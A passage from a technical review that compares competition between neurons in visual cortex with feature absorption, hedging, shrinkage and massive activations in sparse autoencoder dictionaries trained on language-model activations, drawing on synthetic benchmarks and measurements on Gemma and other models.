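The J in the numerator represents the direct connection. The next term adds the two-step routes: two through excitatory cells only, which contribute 2J², and one through the inhibitory population, which contributes −2αJ². The denominator accounts for activity that keeps circulating. With J = 0.5, the influence is 0.5 when α = 1, zero when α = 2 and −0.17 when α = 3. The direct connection is the same in all three cases, so knowing that two populations excite each other directly is not enough to predict whether stimulating one will raise or lower the other's activity.

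Suppressing similar neurons in particular also requires specific wiring, because inhibition that reaches all neurons equally lowers their activity without making similar ones compete more. Sadeh and Clopath simulated a network of 400 excitatory and 400 inhibitory neurons in which similar neurons had stronger connections. When excitatory neurons drove inhibitory ones strongly enough, moderately similar neurons suppressed each other and nearly identical ones excited each other, as in the mouse recordings. Direct excitation falls off quickly as neurons become less similar, but inhibition passes through intermediate cells with varied preferences, which spreads it over a wider range of similarity, so excitation exceeds inhibition only between the most similar neurons.

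Such wiring can also develop through learning. *Learning excitatory-inhibitory neuronal assemblies in recurrent networks* (Mackwood, Naumann and Sprekeler, 2021) simulated 512 pyramidal cells and 64 inhibitory cells, with initially random connections between the two types. The learning rules adjusted these connections in both directions to keep each pyramidal cell's activity near a target of 1 Hz for every stimulus. Before learning, stimulating one pyramidal cell excited similar cells, and after learning it suppressed them. Blocking plasticity in either direction prevented this change. The simulated inhibitory cells represented parvalbumin cells, which showed no orientation-specific recruitment in Ogando's experiments, but the results do not depend on properties unique to that type.

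The model makes suppression weaker evidence for sparse coding. Its learning rules use only a target level of activity, with no reconstruction error or dictionary, yet they produce competition between similar neurons. Chettih and Harvey's result is therefore consistent with sparse coding but could also arise without it.

### Contrast can reverse the effect

The same wiring can produce either sign if the neurons' gain changes. Gain is the increase in a neuron's firing for a given increase in its input. Chau, Miller and Palmigiano (2024), in *Exact linear theory of perturbation response*, derive the condition under which stimulating one excitatory cell suppresses the others on average:

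w_EI w_IE > w_EE (w_II + 1).

Each w is the size of a connection strength, with the receiving cell type written first. The left side is the route from excitatory to inhibitory cells and back. If a common gain γ multiplies every connection, the condition becomes

γ(w_EI w_IE − w_EE w_II) > w_EE.

For example, if w_EE and w_II are both 1 and the product on the left of the original condition is 3, suppression requires a gain above 0.5. At lower gains, the same network amplifies. A visual stimulus raises firing rates, which raises the gain, so Chau and colleagues predict less suppression without a stimulus. They say that the way suppression depends on tuning may also reverse.

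Experiments in ferrets suggest that contrast affects whether neurons amplify or suppress each other. In *Single-cell optogenetic perturbations reveal stimulus-dependent network interactions*, Kong, Barreto and colleagues (2025) stimulated single neurons in ferret V1, where neurons with similar orientation preferences sit together in columns. At low contrast, nearby neurons with high noise correlations amplified each other. At higher contrast, suppression dominated at all distances. In *Single-cell perturbations reveal adaptive, stimulus-dependent recurrence in visual cortex*, Kong (2026) reproduced this reversal in models where excitatory cells are coupled more strongly with inhibitory cells than with each other. The models also predicted strong suppression from inhibitory cells, which further stimulation experiments confirmed.

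Gain cannot be the whole explanation, because Ogando and colleagues found both suppression and completion with the same grey screen, depending on the size of the stimulated group. In the ferrets, changing the contrast reversed the effect of stimulating a single neuron.

### Suppression between different orientations

Competition among similar neurons does not explain the strong suppression between superimposed gratings of different orientations. Wang, Palmigiano and colleagues (2022) tested whether cortical circuits produce this suppression. They mapped the orientation columns of ferret V1 and recorded from neurons with electrodes. They used patterns of light to activate columns that preferred either the recorded neuron's preferred orientation or the perpendicular one, so light could replace the perpendicular grating alone or both gratings.

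With two real gratings, both weakly and strongly firing neurons responded at about half the sum of their responses to each grating alone. When light replaced the perpendicular grating, weakly firing neurons responded with nearly the full sum, and only strongly firing ones fell clearly below it. When light replaced both gratings, activating the perpendicular columns usually increased the response. Wang and colleagues conclude that cortical circuits do not produce a large fraction of the suppression seen with real gratings. Signals from the thalamus, which already grow less than proportionally when stimuli are strong, could produce much of it.

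Stimulation with light only approximates the effect of a grating. The light evoked activity that spread to other columns through cortical connections, and blocking excitatory synapses reduced this spread. The light may also have activated neurons that no grating drives. Extra excitation from either source could have hidden some suppression, so the experiment does not rule out a cortical contribution.

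If the conclusion holds, it helps to explain why an LCA in Zhu and Rozell's simulations suppressed the response to a weak grating much less than real neurons did. The missing suppression may occur before the signal reaches the competing neurons. In that case, the way a strong grating suppresses the response to a weak one in V1 provides little evidence about a dictionary feature that loses to a perpendicular one.

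### Completion and predictions about dictionaries

Competition and completion are two modes of the same cortical circuit, and sparse coding with an independence prior describes only the first. Garrigues and Olshausen's model suggests what the second might contribute, because it learned positive couplings between atoms with similar orientations. Adding a coupling cᵢⱼ to the LCA gives

τ duᵢ/dt = bᵢ − uᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (gᵢⱼ − cᵢⱼ) aⱼ.

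The overlap gᵢⱼ prevents two units from accounting for the same part of the input, while cᵢⱼ raises one unit's activity when a feature that usually accompanies its own is present. Pairs of similar neurons in V1 plausibly have large values of both, and stimulation experiments measure only the net effect. The balance between the two terms would also have to change with activity to reproduce the reversals with group size and contrast.

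Suppression between similar features in V1 is therefore not a reason for a dictionary to lose overlapping ones. In V1, a weak feature beside several similar active ones might be suppressed or strengthened, depending on how many are active, how strong the input is and how closely they match. A standard SAE has no term for either effect, so the activity of other latents can neither suppress nor support a weak feature's latent. If a weak feature goes missing among related ones, the cause could be too strong a sparsity penalty or the lack of support that a cortical circuit might have provided.

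Such support could also produce false detections. When Ogando and colleagues stimulated large groups of cells, their decoder found evidence of an orientation while the mouse was looking at a blank grey screen. A dictionary with a completion term could recover weak features in the same way, but some of its latents would also fire for features that were expected but absent from the activation.

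## Experiments on synthetic data with known features

Stimulating neurons can reveal that they compete, but not which features the dictionary misses as a result. The true features of synthetic data are known, so researchers can count how many a dictionary misses.

### Absorption with four features

In their absorption experiments, Chanin and colleagues tested whether an SAE with four latents could recover four features. The features had perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions and a strength of 1 whenever they were present. One appeared on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When all four appeared independently, the SAE recovered them exactly, with one latent for each.

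The researchers then made one of the 5% features appear only with the 25% feature, keeping its overall frequency the same. This produced full absorption: the parent latent did not fire whenever the child was present. The SAE still recovered the two independent features exactly. The coefficient on the sparsity penalty was only 0.00003, so even a slight penalty is enough to cause absorption when merging doesn't harm the reconstruction.

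Absorption became partial when the parent's strength varied from input to input.

| True parent | True child | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The last three rows follow from the tilt of the child's atom. At an output of 1.27, the atom supplies the whole child and about 0.78 of the parent, whatever the parent's true strength. The parent latent supplies only the rest, which is 0.22 for a parent of strength 1 and nothing for a parent of strength 0.75. A modest drop in the parent's strength is therefore enough to turn off the parent latent when the child is present.

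Absorption was partial when the child feature appeared alone 5% of the time. With both features present, the parent latent's output was 0.67 instead of 1. With the child alone, the child latent's output was 0.95, and its tilted atom added about 0.29 of the parent feature even though the parent was absent.

Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE. They used twelve perpendicular features and set k to 2. The parent appeared on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and each of the other ten features on 15%. Inputs therefore contained 2.14 features on average, so representing each feature with a separate latent would take slightly more than the average of two latents per input that k allows. Full absorption lowers the average to 1.90, within the limit. The experiment therefore shows that BatchTopK can cause absorption when k is slightly too small, but not whether it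 does so when k is large enough.

### Hedging with one latent

In their hedging experiments, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with a single latent on two perpendicular features. The first feature appeared on 25% of inputs. They varied how often the second appeared with and without the first, then measured the cosine similarity between the latent and each feature.

| Second feature's frequency with the first | Without the first | Second feature's component in the latent | Effect of a stronger sparsity penalty |
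|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | None | Not needed |
| 20% | 0% | Positive | None |
| 20% | 10% | Positive | Can remove it |
| 10% | 20% | Negative | None |

In the nested case, the one-to-four mixture of child and parent has a cosine of about 0.24 with the child and 0.97 with the parent. A latent can therefore match its intended feature almost perfectly by cosine and still contain a substantial part of another feature.

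When the features were correlated but not nested, the single latent mixed the two at a penalty coefficient of 0.001 but not at 0.1. An SAE with two latents recovered both the correlated and the anti-correlated pair exactly, even at the weaker penalty. Correlations of this size therefore caused errors only when the SAE had too few latents, whereas nesting caused errors with either one latent or two.

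Hedging adds a positive component of the child feature to the parent latent's encoder weights, while absorption adds a negative one. Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two effects cancel in a Matryoshka SAE whose first latent also had to reconstruct the input alone. A weight β set how much that reconstruction counted. When the parent had three children, each present in 15% of the parent's occurrences, β = 0.25 produced an almost perfect parent latent.

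The balance depended on the children's frequencies. When the three children appeared in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's occurrences, no single weight suited them all. At β = 0.17, roughly the best value the researchers found, the parent latent still slightly hedged the most common child and slightly absorbed the rarest. They started the SAE at the correct solution, so the experiment tests whether training stays there, not whether training would reach it from a random start.

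### Too few active latents

A dictionary with a latent for every feature can still mix features if too few latents are allowed to fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (*Sparse but Wrong*, 2025) tested this with five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were not correlated with each other.

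A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. The researchers then started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the shared feature, but no component of one another's features. When the researchers reversed the correlations, the added component became negative. As in hedging, an active latent compensates for a feature whose own latent cannot fire.

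A repeat of the test used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and an average of 11 active features. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, and the latents for common features were the most distorted. At an L0 of 18, some latents were still mixtures, but many were correct.

The reconstruction error did not reveal that the trained SAE had learned the wrong dictionary. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true dictionary and the same L0 had an error of 4.88. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the wrong dictionary explained more than twice as much variance as the true one. A researcher who compared SAEs by their reconstruction at a fixed L0 would therefore reject the correct dictionary.

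Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a warning sign that does not require knowing the true features. They project many inputs onto every atom and rank the results. An input should have almost no projection onto a pure atom whose feature it lacks, so projections ranked below the expected number of active features should be small. In the 50-feature model, a score based on these lower-ranked projections was lowest at the true L0 of 11. JumpReLU SAEs, which use a penalty instead of a fixed count, settled near the correct L0 over a wide range of penalty strengths, so at least in this simple setting, a poorly chosen penalty did less damage than a poorly chosen count.

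### A benchmark with 16,384 features

The small models have no overlap between features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, combined overlap with correlation and hierarchy in a benchmark of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. A program generates each input in four steps:

1. It draws a set of correlated random numbers, one per feature, and switches on each feature whose number exceeds a threshold. The threshold determines how common the feature is.
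2. It switches off any child whose parent is off. If several children of one parent are on, it keeps one at random.
3. It gives each active feature a strength, which averages between 4 and 5, and scales a child's strength with its parent's.
4. It multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds the results, along with a constant.

The program's target frequencies range from 0.05% to 40% of inputs, and about 34 features are active at once. The hierarchy contains 10,880 of the features, in 128 trees. On average, a feature overlaps its closest neighbour by 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

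They recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because language models probably also have more features than any SAE has latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which trains 35 SAEs on the same data, assumes that a dictionary of this size learns roughly the 4,096 most common features, which would leave the other 12,288 without a latent.

A latent's precision is the share of its firings on which its best-matching feature is present, and its recall is the share of that feature's occurrences on which it fires. The F1 score combines the two and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average F1 over latents, so a feature without a latent doesn't lower the average.

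None of the SAEs came close to 1. Matryoshka SAEs did best, reaching about 0.88 despite poor reconstruction. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs performed similarly. Raising the L0 from 15 to 45 increased recall and reduced precision. In a version with deeper trees, SAEs with a plain L1 penalty did poorly on every measure.

### What limits recovery on the benchmark

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also used the true labels to train a linear probe for each of the 4,096 most common features. The probes averaged an F1 of 0.974. Like a latent in a standard SAE, a probe uses a single weighted sum of the input, so this limit lowers the average F1 by at most 0.026 on this data. Most of the gap between the best SAE and a perfect score comes from the weights and thresholds learned in SAE training.

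The benchmark makes single-pass detection fairly easy. Activations have an average length of 28, so their projection onto an unrelated direction is typically about 28/√768, or 1. Most features are several times stronger than this. These conditions are close to the favourable case in the 2015 proof about fixed cutoffs, where the strengths of active features do not vary widely.

Adding competition to the encoder did not help recover the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time. At each step, the encoder picks the atom with the largest projection on what remains of the input, then subtracts that atom's contribution so that two latents don't explain the same part of the input. These SAEs had the best reconstruction, but their F1 scores were poor and their atoms matched the true features badly.

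To test the role of overlap, the researchers varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features constant. With fewer dimensions, and therefore more overlap, the other SAEs reconstructed the input less well. The Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed it better but recovered the features less accurately. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that a more flexible encoder can use accidental overlaps to reduce reconstruction error without finding the true features. However, the experiment changes the encoder and the dictionary together, so it does not show how well Matching Pursuit would detect features if it had the correct atoms.

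As the standard deviation of the features' strengths rose from 0.5 to 10, the atoms matched the true directions better, but F1 fell for every SAE. This is probably because strong occurrences make a direction easier to learn, while weak ones are hard to distinguish from interference. Part of the fall in F1 may be an artefact. At a standard deviation of 10, about a third of the strengths come out negative and the program sets them to zero. The benchmark still counts those features as present, although no detector could find them.

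Stronger correlations lowered F1 only slightly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the hierarchy and the overlap, which remained in place, had larger effects.

### When a parent replaces its children

A dictionary can also keep a general feature and lose the specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when this reduces the cost. They consider a family such as fruit, with apple, banana and pear as children. The parent has direction v, and each child has direction

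uᵢ = v + αrᵢ,

where rᵢ is the part unique to that child. The unique parts have length one and are perpendicular to v and to one another. If k children are active, the input is

x = kv + α Σ rᵢ,

with the sum taken over the active children. Using one latent per child gives a perfect reconstruction and costs λk, where λ is the penalty for each active latent. Using only a parent latent costs λ for the latent and α²k for the missing unique parts. The two costs are equal at

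λc = α²k/(k − 1).

When λ is above this boundary, using the parent alone gives a lower loss. For α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.5 with two active children and 0.31 with five. With one active child, the parent alone never gives a lower loss. A family therefore loses its distinctions more easily if its members are similar (small α) or if many of them appear together.

Zhang and colleagues call this outcome absorption, but Chanin and colleagues use the word for almost the reverse. In HiPACE, the parent latent fires and the children have no latents, whereas in the four-feature experiment the child latent fires and the parent latent has gaps. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the difference and do not claim that their boundary predicts such gaps.

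The formula compares only two ways of coding the family, and a third can have a lower loss than both. With two active children and α = 0.5, a single child atom at strength 1.8 leaves an error of 0.45, less than the parent atom's 0.5, and also uses only one latent. At the boundary, this code has a total loss of 0.95, while the other two have a loss of 1. So the boundary is not always where the best dictionary loses its child atoms.

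### Do trained dictionaries obey the boundary?

Zhang and colleagues report that the boundary matched their synthetic data to within 15% in all 30 settings. They calculated the loss of the two codes on each of 20,000 inputs, without using a trained SAE, and recorded the penalty at which the parent came to have the lower loss on half of the inputs with at least two active children. The formula comes from the same two losses, so the match mainly confirms that the most common number of active children can be used in place of the full range.

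In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs, varying the number of latents allowed to fire because these SAEs have no λ. The switch from child atoms to a parent atom occurred within one latent of the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which all had families of 16 children, the prediction was off by three latents. In those cases, the dictionary kept a parent atom alongside atoms for the children's unique parts, a mixture that matches neither of the two codes.

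Zhang and colleagues also tested SAEs trained on Pythia-160m, a small language model, using families of nouns from the lexical database WordNet. They predicted in a preregistration that a single latent would less often be the strongest for every member of a family with a higher boundary. They required a correlation of −0.6 or lower but found +0.41. They attribute much of this to family size, because one latent is more likely to be the strongest throughout a small family by chance, but they accept that the theory may also fail to transfer.

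They then developed another measure, which compares how closely the dictionary's atoms match the parent direction and the child directions. After fixing the method, they applied it to new families and found correlations of −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11, both in the predicted direction. Groups of unrelated nouns did not produce correlations this strong.

This result supports only part of the theory. To estimate the boundary for a real family, Zhang and colleagues replaced k, the number of active children, with the total number of children. They then controlled for that total, which leaves α as almost the only source of variation. The correlations therefore suggest that parent atoms are relatively prominent in families whose members are similar, but the analysis does not test how the boundary depends on k or where it lies.

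### When neither recovery nor merging occurs

The concepts of absorption and hedging apply only when a dictionary's atoms roughly match the features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found conditions in which training never produces such a dictionary. The data had 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions and strengths between 1 and 2. Plascencia arranged them in 128 pairs and varied the share of pairs in which one feature appeared only with the other. The SAEs used a ReLU and an L1 penalty.

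Plascencia trained 200 SAEs under ten conditions and found no full recoveries and no merges. A full recovery required every feature to have its own atom, with a cosine of at least 0.95 between them. A merge required an atom that was almost exactly a mixture of two features and close to neither. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained on small random batches as is usual in practice, covered all 165 planned conditions and also produced no full recoveries or merges. Doubling the training time in one condition raised the typical feature's best cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729.

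Nesting made almost no difference to how many features the dictionaries recovered. In the larger set of runs, 4.6% of features had a matching atom in the best condition without nesting, and 4.5% did in the best condition with every pair nested. But the dictionaries recovered so few independent features that this comparison could hardly have shown any harm from nesting. The design also made each nested child 32 times rarer than an unnested feature, so it cannot separate the effect of nesting from that of rarity.

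The codes were far from sparse. With independent features and the strongest penalty, about 123 of 256 latents were active on each input, compared with eight true features. That many latents can reconstruct a 64-dimensional signal almost perfectly without matching its true features.

The encoder may be part of the problem. If its weights equalled the true directions, eight active features with a typical overlap of 0.125 would give each absent feature interference with a standard deviation of about 0.54. Roughly eight absent features would then receive interference above 1, the minimum strength of an active feature, so there would be about as many false alarms as active features. An iterative solver could remove much of this interference. Plascencia lists the one-pass encoder among the possible causes but did not compare it with exact sparse coding, so it is unclear from the data whether poor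 inhibition, the training path or something else is responsible.

The counts also depend on the strict definitions. The hedged latent from the one-latent experiment would count as a correct match here because its cosine with its main feature is 0.97, even though it also contains another feature at a quarter of the main feature's strength.

### Frequencies, strengths and overlap

The designs differ most in how much the features interfere with each other. When the feature directions are random, the interference depends on how many features are active, how strong they are and how much they overlap.

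| Experiments | Typical overlap | Feature strength relative to interference | Rarest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption, hedging and low L0 | 0 | No interference | 1 in 200 inputs |
| SynthSAEBench | 0.04 | About 4 to 5 times | 1 in 2,000 |
| Plascencia, without nesting | 0.125 | About 3 times | 1 in 32 |

With perpendicular features, which don't interfere with each other, SAEs fail only when the features are correlated or nested. On SynthSAEBench, they recover many features imperfectly, and in Plascencia's data they recover almost none, even when the features are independent. The SAEs also differ in how they control sparsity, so interference may not fully explain these results. Still, results from perpendicular features cannot show how much damage poor inhibition does.

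Co-occurring features are the best tested of the five kinds of signal. The direction of mixing follows the sign of the correlation in every small model. But the amount of mixing depends on the chosen frequencies, the number of latents and the L0, none of which is known for a language model.

No design includes a feature that is weak whenever it appears. SynthSAEBench varies a feature's strength from one occurrence to the next, so the SAE can learn the direction of a sometimes weak feature from its strong occurrences. A feature with a constant strength of 1 among features of strength 4 to 5 would be about as large as the interference and might never get an atom.

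Experiments on synthetic data have only partly tested rare features. Each SAE on SynthSAEBench is trained on 200 million samples, so even a feature present on one in 2,000 inputs appears about 100,000 times. Some features in language models may be more than 500 times rarer.

Strong overlap between features is also mostly missing. SynthSAEBench assigns directions at random, so a child is no closer to its parent than to an unrelated feature. In HiPACE, two children overlap by 1/(1 + α²), or 0.8 for α = 0.5, but they also share a parent, so their overlap is tied to the hierarchy. Neither design contains a pair like Spanish and Portuguese, which have similar directions but rarely appear together. Both also lack strongly opposed features, which are especially hard for an LCA with a soft threshold to detect together.

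None of these experiments include context-dependent features. Each input is independent of the one before it, so the data has no equivalent of surrounding words. Testing such features would require synthetic sequences in which earlier inputs change which features are likely to appear later.

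## Measurements on language-model dictionaries: weak, rare and co-occurring features

To count what a language-model dictionary misses, researchers need a substitute for the true features, which are unknown. Spelling is a convenient substitute because a word's first letter is unambiguous and language models can identify it.

### The first-letter test

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption by asking Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of single-token words. Each prompt gave a few solved examples and then a new word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word. If the probe for S correctly identified words starting with S, the activations contained that information. They then passed the same activations through Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models.

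For each letter, one or a few latents clearly resembled the probe, but no SAE classified the words as well as the probes did. The letter latents had high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0.

One SAE in layer 3, with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 59, has a latent for words that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". Instead, a latent for variants of the word "short" fires. Its cosine with the S probe is 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount of the S direction. Removing this latent affected the model's spelling of the word far more than removing any other. After the researchers took the S component out of the latent's atom, removing the latent had no significant effect.

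An analyst could easily overlook a cosine of 0.12. The merged atom in the earlier two-feature example had a cosine of 0.71 with the parent because the child had only one property of its own. The word "short" has many other properties, so its atom needs to tilt only slightly to absorb the letter.

To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues used four steps:

1. They chose the latents that represent a letter, adding another latent only if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. A dictionary with separate latents for capital and lowercase L therefore doesn't count as failing.
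2. They found words that the probe classified correctly but on which all of these latents were silent.
3. For each such word, they estimated how much removing each active latent would lower the model's score for the correct letter relative to the other letters.
4. They counted an absorption if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0.

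The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. The cosine condition is lenient, since about one in nine random directions in 2,304 dimensions would meet it. Whether a case counts as an absorption therefore depends mostly on the size of the effect.

The absorption rate was higher in SAEs with 65,536 latents than in those with 16,384, and it rose as L0 fell. Both trends agree with the theory. Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of SAEs and found absorption in all of them, including L1-penalty SAEs trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs trained on Llama.

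The absorption rate probably understates the problem, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt. But spelling is an unusually strict hierarchy, since every occurrence of "short" starts with S. Features that only tend to occur together may be absorbed less.

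### Hedging and too few active latents

Absorption leaves the parent's atom unchanged, whereas hedging tilts it. In their hedging experiments, Chanin and colleagues used this difference to tell the two apart. They trained an SAE, added 64 latents, and continued training it alongside a copy without the additions. If an old atom had contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the atom should shift along the new atoms. The hedging degree is

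h = average over old atoms of (‖P_new δᵢ‖ − ‖P_rand δᵢ‖),

where δᵢ is the difference between old atom i in the two SAEs, P_new projects onto the space spanned by the new atoms, and P_rand projects onto the space spanned by 64 random directions.

The researchers varied the SAE width on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B from 128 to 65,536 latents. The hedging degree was much higher at 4,096 latents and below, and did not reach zero even at the largest width. L0 mattered far less, although BatchTopK SAEs with a very low L0 had a somewhat higher hedging degree. Width therefore has opposite effects on hedging and absorption in a real model, as the theory predicts.

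However, a low hedging degree does not show that a wide dictionary has pure atoms, because the measure captures only the hedging that 64 extra latents remove, and many other features may still be missing. Random directions are also a weak comparison, because activations vary mostly along a few directions, and the new atoms and the shifts in the old ones may both tend to lie along those directions even without hedging.

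Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied low L0 by training BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Their warning score rises when atoms are mixtures. Because the true L0 is unknown, they compared the score with results on more than 100 classification tasks in which a classifier could use only a few latents. In layer 5 of Gemma and layer 7 of Llama, classification was best at an L0 of about 200, and the warning score rose sharply below that. Many SAEs on Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring them, have an L0 below 100, so their atoms may be more mixed than necessary.

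The warning score did not always identify a single best L0. In the Gemma layer, the score was nearly flat over a wide range around its minimum. In layer 12, an L0 of 750 gave more near-zero projections than an L0 of 200, but also a separate group of large ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others.

In the spelling test, the letter latents were best at lower L0 values, about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. The two results don't strictly conflict, because they come from different types of SAE and the spelling result relies on one latent per letter. But they make it unlikely that one L0 suits every feature.

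### Shrinkage

In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (2024), Wright and Sharkey drew attention to shrinkage, the suppression of feature strengths, in language-model dictionaries. They cited an experiment on Pythia-70M in which replacing layer 2's activations with an SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 25 to 40. They linked such losses to shrinkage.

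Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measured shrinkage with γ, which compares the scale of the reconstructions with that of the original activations. A value of 1 means no bias, and a lower value means shrinkage. In both a one-layer model and Pythia-2.8B, γ was below 1 for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and fell further as the penalty increased, while for gated SAEs it was close to 1.

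A gated SAE applies the sparsity penalty to whether a latent fires but not to how strongly it fires. In the main version, the encoder computes both from the same directions, which makes it equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder. The result therefore agrees with the theory of soft and hard thresholds.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tested whether shrinkage was the only damage the L1 penalty caused. They froze the directions of an ordinary SAE and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but achieved only a small part of the gated SAE's improvement in reconstruction, so the penalty must also have led the ordinary SAE to learn worse directions.

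At many of the sites tested, gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs for the same fidelity. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that ordinary SAEs tend to have many weakly active latents, which the gate's threshold would remove. In theory, some of these latents would be false alarms from leftover interference and others would be real weak features, but the measurements do not distinguish between them.

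γ would not reveal the loss of a weak feature either. Suppose an activation contains two perpendicular features with strengths of 1 and 0.2. An encoder that reproduces the first exactly and drops the second shortens the activation by only 2%. So although Gated and JumpReLU encoders correct the strength of the features they detect, a γ near 1 is little evidence that they detect the weak ones.

### Massive activations

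In the cat recordings, a strong grating almost abolished the response to a weak one. Many language models contain a much larger imbalance in strength. At a few token positions, often the first, a few entries of the activation are enormous. These massive activations depend little on the text and cause other tokens to attend to their positions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

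This distorts the usual measure of reconstruction, the share of variance left unexplained. SAEs reproduce the dominant direction almost perfectly. If that direction has a share w of the variance, then

unexplained share outside it ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w).

An SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the remaining variance unexplained. The unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 890 times the unexplained share of the total. For Gemma-2-2B, where w is 0.78, this ratio is only about 4.6.

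Among released dictionaries, the median factor was 98.8 for Qwen Scope before filtering out extreme activations, 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, and 1.02 to 1.05 for the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. Much of the variation comes from preprocessing. OpenAI centres and rescales each activation before encoding it, and without the rescaling the factor for one of its dictionaries would be 10.9 instead of 1.03.

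The problem so far comes from averaging, but competition appears in how a TopK SAE uses its active latents. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with k = 64. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents had atoms at least slightly aligned with the dominant direction, which left little capacity for anything else.

If a signal is 10v, a dictionary can rebuild it with one atom aligned with v, or with two atoms at 45 degrees to either side of v, each with a coefficient of 7.07, because their sideways components cancel. TopK does not favour either solution. An L1 penalty, the kind that also causes shrinkage, favours the single atom because its coefficient is 10, whereas the two atoms' coefficients sum to 14.1. On GPT-2, researchers measured the importance of a latent by how much removing it worsens the model's predictions. Adding such a penalty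 to TopK raised the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared in another training run from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and reconstruction changed by less than 1%.

Delisle and Tan also removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the SAE's output. The reconstruction error outside that direction fell by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% for the other models tested. The dominant direction had therefore obscured other signals, but the effect was large only in Qwen.

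The resemblance to the cortex is partial. In both cases, a strong signal reduces the representation of signals perpendicular to it, which competition based on overlap would not do directly. But in the cat, the response to the weak grating was reduced only while the strong one was present. In GPT-2, about 84% of the reduction in error came from ordinary tokens, which have no massive activation to mask other signals. Much of the damage must therefore have occurred during learning, when the dictionary used atoms for the dominant direction. Few tokens have massive activations, so the damage per token could still be larger on those tokens.

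Rescaling might make an SAE more like the cortex. Dividing an activation by its length, much as the cortex normalizes for contrast, shrinks every ordinary feature when a massive activation is present. TopK's ranking would stay the same, but a latent with a fixed threshold could stop activating. A direct test would compare one known feature in activations with and without a massive component. Delisle and Tan instead measured overall error, which reflects both strong and weak features.

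### Weak features and the unexplained remainder

Standard SAEs in these experiments left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Delisle and Tan cite a study by Engels, Smith and Tegmark showing that a linear function of the activation can predict much of an SAE's error. Missing features could produce such an error, but the finding does not establish whether those features are weak, rare or too numerous for the dictionary.

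Some may be signals that the model spreads over many directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a behaviour, such as reasoning, that usually comes with a simple cue, such as the word "wait". In its idealised model, the cue occupies one coordinate and the rest of the behaviour varies across many, so the sparsity penalty favours the cue.

With the soft threshold of 0.4 from the earlier examples, a cue of strength 1 comes out as 0.6. If the rest of the behaviour also has a total strength of 1 but is spread evenly over 25 perpendicular atoms, each coefficient is 0.2, which is below the threshold, so all of them become zero. The code then represents the cue and none of the rest, although the two were equally strong. This is a theoretical result about sparse coding with ideal atoms, and it does not measure how much reasoning a trained SAE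 misses.

There is little direct evidence on low-amplitude features in language models, so the predicted cutoff for weak features remains largely untested. The studies of shrinkage and massive activations measure total reconstruction, and the spelling test does not vary how strongly the model represents a letter. A more informative experiment would add a known direction to real activations at several strengths and record how often the matching latent fires.

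### Rare features and training seeds

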